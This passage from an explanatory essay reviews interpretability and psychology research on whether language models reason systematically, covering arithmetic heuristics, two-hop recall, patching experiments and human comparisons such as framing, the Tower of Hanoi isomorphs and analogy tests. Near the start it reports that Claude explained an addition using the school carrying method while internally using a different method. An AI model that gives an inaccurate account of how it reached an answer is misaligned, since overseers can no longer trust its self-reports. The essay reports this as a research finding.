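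When Claude added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. The estimate only has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The school method is valid and gives 95, so checking the explanation for errors could not have revealed that the model had used a different method.

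The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. To predict the publication year, Claude had to add 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude therefore used the same small rule on problems with very different wording and content, as a systematic method would require.

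### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by having learned that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences of this kind.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active before the answer. They suppressed these and activated the features for California, which they had identified from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento". It must have used the state to choose the capital, because a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. But the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the two-step method and a shortcut at once.

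The same experiment could help show which method a model uses on height puzzles. If the model follows a chain of people, changing its internal record of the person it has reached should make it continue from a different place in the chain. A model using the points rule would have no such record to change, because it never works through the people in the middle.

One success with well-known facts doesn't show that a model can combine any two facts this way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models pairs of new facts separately, then asked questions that required both. The models did well when they could write out the steps but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) recommends excluding questions that a model might answer from only part of the text.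 If a model still answers "Austin" after Dallas is removed from the sentence, its original answer is weak evidence that it took two steps.

### Repairing failures after rewording

Patching can also help locate what goes wrong when a model solves a problem but fails a reworded version. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in school mathematics problems or rewrote the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They took 60 such failures from each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then copied activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time, at the places where the two texts differed.

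| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered by patching some layer | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Recovered by switching off the neurons in some layer | 46 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Recovered by a general correction | 27 of 222 | 16 of 305 | 14 of 195 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of the other two models are spread out, but the results allow other explanations. If only a name has changed, copying the original activations at that name into an early layer nearly restores the original question, so a recovery may show only that the patch undid the rewording. By the same reasoning, patching Qwen's early layers should have worked at least sometimes, even if its failures were spread out. Rewriting a number can shift the later tokens so that the two texts no longer line up, which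 may have interfered with the patching, although this would have affected Llama-3 too.

The second row of the table is also surprising, because switching off the neurons in a single layer repaired almost half of Qwen's failures, which patching never did. Some of these answers may have been so finely balanced between right and wrong that many disturbances would have corrected them. Han and colleagues report no comparison with random changes, so we can't tell how many answers were like this.

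The general correction was the average difference in activity between original and reworded problems. Even for Llama-3, it repaired only 12% of the failures. A patch uses information from a successful run on the same problem, which is useful for diagnosis but unavailable to a model given only the reworded question.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The largest model solved 75% of the multiplications as symbols, 65% as word problems and 97% as code. Many of the same arithmetic neurons were important in all three formats. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a format the model had answered correctly into one it had answered incorrectly fixed over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying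 the activity of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none.

They infer that the formats share the same arithmetic machinery and that failures occur when this machinery is in the wrong state. The first inference is well supported. But the copied neurons are in the later layers, by which point the successful run had already computed much of the answer. Copying them may simply transfer that answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original failure came from misreading the problem or from misapplying the rules.

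Typing errors seem to lower accuracy by first disrupting how the model reads the problem. A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, which draw attention away from the rest of the text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, restored the original tokens' content, the original pattern of attention, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the content recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring only the attention made accuracy worse, because it directed attention to the right positions while they still held the wrong content. The estimates are rough because each condition had only 100 problems, and restoring both produced no clear recovery in one of the four models.

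### Tracing memorisation token by token

Another way to look for recall is to compare each token of a model's written reasoning with its training data. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. At each token, they took the model's 20 most probable choices and counted how often each followed the preceding words in the data. If the model's ranking matches the ranking by frequency, the token gets a high score for local memorisation. They calculated two similar scores by comparing the choices with words in the question and with words earlier in the answer.

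In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It appeared six times, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The wrong token had a local score of 0.81 and a score of 0.03 for the question, which suggests that a common phrase had more influence than the list.

Local memorisation had the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary school mathematics problems. This doesn't mean it caused 67% of the errors, because one score will usually be highest even when all three are low. The method also finds only a correlation, since it doesn't alter anything to test whether the familiar phrase produced the mistake. The scores still have some practical value, because in those problems and unusual versions of them, the token with the highest score was wrong 46% of the time, compared with 16% for a token picked at random.

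Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual problems. Familiar phrases often fit familiar problems, so evidence that a model relied on them doesn't by itself show faulty reasoning.

### Do many rules of thumb amount to reasoning?

Nikankin and colleagues place the rules they found between memorisation and a robust algorithm. The case against calling them reasoning is that each covers only part of the task. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with results between 1,500 and 1,800. A model could learn enough rules to pass every test up to 1,000 and have none that work beyond that. Its mistakes would also be hard to predict. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, even though it could write every answer as a single token.

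On the other hand, these rules differ from the cues in earlier sections because they use information that is relevant to the answer. The last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. Together with a good enough estimate of the sum, that digit determines the answer, however the problem is worded. The school method also relies on memorised facts about single digits, and nobody says that a child who uses it isn't reasoning.

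Whether a method is systematic depends on how its rules combine. The school method needs only 200 memorised cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and it is systematic because it reuses them in every column of a number of any length. A collection of rules tied to particular ranges needs new rules as the numbers grow, so it is not systematic in the same sense, even if it is accurate within its range. Claude's rule for 6 and 9 could belong to either kind of system. To find out which, a researcher would have to test the model on longer numbers and check whether it reuses the rule in each column.

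A model can also make up for rules that work only over a limited range by writing out its work, applying the rules to one column at a time and recording the carries in the text. Finding rules of thumb inside one step therefore doesn't show that the whole solution is a shortcut. It also doesn't show how the model chooses the next step, which might depend on whether the problem looks familiar.

### From small models to the strongest ones

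Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which is almost nine times as large. But Han and colleagues found very different patterns in three models of about the same size, so a result from one small model may not apply even to another of similar size. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

Some evidence suggests that larger models share more of their internal processing across wordings. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors did less damage at 70 billion parameters, but they couldn't examine the inside of GPT-5.4. When one word in ten contained a mistyped character, its accuracy fell by 9 points with reasoning turned off and 15 with it turned on. We can't tell from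 those scores whether the cause was the same as in the small models.

Outside researchers generally can't patch the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't release the parameters. Developers can, but the methods may not yet work on long solutions. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic reported that understanding how the model handled even a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work. A reasoning model may write thousands of words on a hard problem. The studies of small models show which methods a network can learn and how to test for them, but not which method a current leading model used to prove a theorem.

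## How people do on the same tests

Psychologists can't copy activity from one person's brain into another's, so they have long studied thinking by rewording and disguising problems. People are also the standard example of reasoners, so if most people fail a test, a model's failure on it doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't reason.

### One choice described in two ways

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another 155 students chose between the same options, worded as deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

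In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently given the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The ambiguity objection has some force here, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might assume that a few of them would survive too. Another of their experiments avoids this problem and has a right answer. They gave 150 people two choices to make together:

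- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. People could easily recognise the better option, but most didn't do the simple addition that would have revealed it.

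### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

Changing a puzzle's story can make people take much longer to solve it, even if they eventually succeed. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared several versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, some of them about monsters holding globes. In the "move" version, monsters pass globes to each other, so the monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the disks. In the "change" version, the monsters correspond to the disks and the sizes of their globes to the pegs, so each move changes the size of a globe. The possible moves match exactly in all versions.

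In *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report that people took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the ordinary puzzle. In earlier experiments by Hayes and Simon, people took about twice as long to solve "change" puzzles as "move" puzzles.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in the "change" version, people had to imagine the globe's new size before comparing it with another globe. The rules were also harder to remember. In a computer simulation of the solvers, memory held about five items. At first, each main rule took up three or four of these in the "move" version and four or five in the "change" version. That left little room for keeping track of the monsters and globes, and even less for planning.

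At first, people moved slowly and got no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves at a time, they finished in about a minute, at nearly the same speed in every version. The disguise therefore mattered mostly while people were learning the rules.

Solving one version of the Tower of Hanoi problem didn't immediately help people with another. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) trained people on a "move" puzzle and then gave them "change" puzzles. The training had no effect on their first attempt, and a benefit appeared only by the third.

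### A solution people knew but didn't use

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on any road leading to it, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. Of the 12 students who then heard that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 did, and 2 of those 3 gave an incomplete version and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. In a separate experiment,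 8% of the students who had read no story found the solution.

The groups with and without the hint remembered the general's story about equally well, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Most students in the second group probably could have used the story but didn't notice it was relevant. These groups were small, but Pedone and colleagues (2001) describe a similar pattern across Gick and Holyoak's experiments. About 10% of people solved the problem without a story, 30% solved it after reading a very different story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

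A model that solves a familiar problem but fails a disguised one may, like people, have trouble recognising where a method applies. A tester can check by telling it that the familiar problem might help. If it then succeeds, it was able to apply the method but needed a hint to do so, which is still a failure of systematic reasoning.

### Experts and beginners

People get better at recognising structure as they learn a subject. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) had eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, summarises the study's famous finding that novices group problems by surface features, such as whether they involve a slope or a pendulum, while experts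 group them by principles, such as the conservation of energy.

The contrast may be less sharp than it sounds. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes and reported different findings from the original study. Sorting problems also differs from solving them, since a student may group two slope problems together and still solve each by the right principle.

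If invariance grows with expertise, it varies by degree and by subject. Someone who recognises a mechanics problem however it is presented may still be misled by the monster puzzles. We should expect the same unevenness in a model, so a failure on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence about how it handles subjects it has been trained on much more.

### Believable conclusions

The experiments described so far tested only people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five language models on the same logic problems, with believable, unbelievable or meaningless content. The models included GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

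In the easiest problems, people and models had to work out what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". Both did well, and believability made no clear difference to their accuracy.

Believability mattered more when people had to judge whether an argument was valid. For example, people often accept the argument that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. It is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Both people and models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one, so people evidently also use the shortcut of judging an argument by its conclusion.

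The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, people have to turn over D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Many choose D and 3 instead. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

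Everyone in the study had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People as a group did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also tended to do better with realistic rules.

People and models made different mistakes, however. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often than people and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. This difference partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' probabilities, so it is only tentative evidence that people and models reached their answers in different ways.

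Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Alternatively, both people and models may have learned to favour believable conclusions because these are usually true. Neither explanation implies that the models reasoned as people do. But the study does show that we can't use sensitivity to content to deny that models reason unless we also deny that people do.

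### Unfamiliar alphabets and moved blanks

People have done better than models in other comparisons. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that similar problems were in GPT-3's training data, so they shuffled the alphabet, and GPT-3 did much worse. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the new problems were valid.

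Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made a broader comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using shuffled alphabets, alphabets of symbols, and grids of digits with one entry missing. In a simple grid, the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter problems, all alphabets | 75 | 35 | 45 |
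| Digit grids, blank at the end | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Digit grids, blank in a random place | 77 | 48 | 48 |
| Grids with symbols, blank at the end | 70 | 79 | 79 |

On the original grids, both models did better than people. When the blank moved, the models lost 33 points, while people did no worse than before. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine checks, so it had probably parsed the layout correctly. The drop may have occurred because a blank at the end makes the answer the next item in the text, which is what a language model is trained to predict. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the results, so the models weren't relying on memorized sequences of particular digits.

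On the simplest letter problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. On harder letter problems, both people and models did badly. With one added complication, such as a reversed target string, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%.

Lewis and Mitchell also asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories was more analogous to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Both did worse when Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct story so that its sentences no longer resembled those of the third story. GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%, so people had probably been using the surface resemblance too.

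### Is it the analogy or the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this work and to Hodel and West in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. One alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", a solver could convert the letters to their positions, so that 6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10, and then do the same with the other string. Language models of the time were bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people.

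Lewis and Mitchell answer that the problem can be solved without counting. A solver only has to see that n comes after t, then find the letter that follows the last one in the new string. In their checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. This is a strong reply, because a model that can find the next letter has the ability this problem requires.

When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code to count, they also let it write out its reasoning and asked again whenever it declined to answer. Without code, they had told it to give only the answer. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the written steps. Even so, it shows that GPT-4 could do better than it did at first.

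Neither side tested the reasoning models that came later. On the easier linguistics problems that Khouja and colleagues used, disguising the problems lowered such models' scores about as much as it lowered people's.

Mitchell's group has since compared people with newer models on abstract visual puzzles (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, 2025). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers also examined the rules that solvers gave for their answers. When models received the grids as text, even the best ones often relied on surface features, and they stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy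 alone would therefore have overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

### What makes a comparison fair

Lewis and Mitchell expected people to take 20 to 30 minutes over 14 letter problems, or one to two minutes each. People also saw a worked example first. The models had to answer immediately, because Lewis and Mitchell were checking a claim about immediate answers, and the prompt that worked best for the models had no example. Comparing people and models at their best would mean letting both work through the problem.

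Tools affect people's performance as much as time does. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate the monster "change" puzzle on a screen solved it in half the time others took with pencil and paper. If a model can run code and a person can't take notes, a difference in their scores may reflect their tools more than their reasoning.

Human scores also depend on who takes the test. Linguists did far better than online workers on the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used to test for word overlap, so a model could beat the online workers and still lose to the linguists. Some people also don't try very hard, so Lewis and Mitchell included attention checks and paid a dollar for each correct answer about the stories.

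Invariance is also harder to measure in people. A person who has just read one version of the disease problem may recognise the other and make her answers agree, so psychologists usually give the versions to different people. They can compare averages, but they can't tell which individuals would have changed their answers. A model that keeps no record of earlier conversations can answer each version without having seen the other. Comparing a model's robust correctness over many wordings with people's average accuracy on one is therefore unfair, because the human figure would probably be lower too if each person had to be right every time.

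Testers should also compare the mistakes that people and models make, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish answers that follow a valid but unintended rule from random letters. For example, someone who turns "i j k l" into "i j k e" has followed the rule "replace the last letter with e". Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people.

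### Do people's excuses apply to models?

People's failures on a test may not excuse a model's. People often fail for reasons that psychologists understand, such as limited working memory, and those reasons may not apply to the model. In the monster puzzle, the rules stay in the model's prompt and are available before every move. If the model still did much worse on the "change" version than on the "move" version, forgetting the rules would be a poor explanation.

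Limited memory doesn't explain all human failures, though. The disease problem is only a few lines long, and Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the general's story well. Models also have limits that people don't share, such as a fixed amount of computation for each token. Human failures on a test show that a reasoner can fail it, but they don't explain why a particular model did.

We excuse many human errors because they disappear with the right help. Everyone chose the better pair of gambles once they saw the totals, and nearly everyone solved the tumour problem after a hint. We can judge a model the same way. A tester could give it both monster puzzles and have it write down every monster's globe after each move. If the gap in performance disappears, the model was probably losing track of the globes. If the gap remains, the tester could reword the "change" puzzle to be about disks and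 pegs. A model that then solves it can carry out the method, but couldn't recognise the puzzle when it was about monsters.
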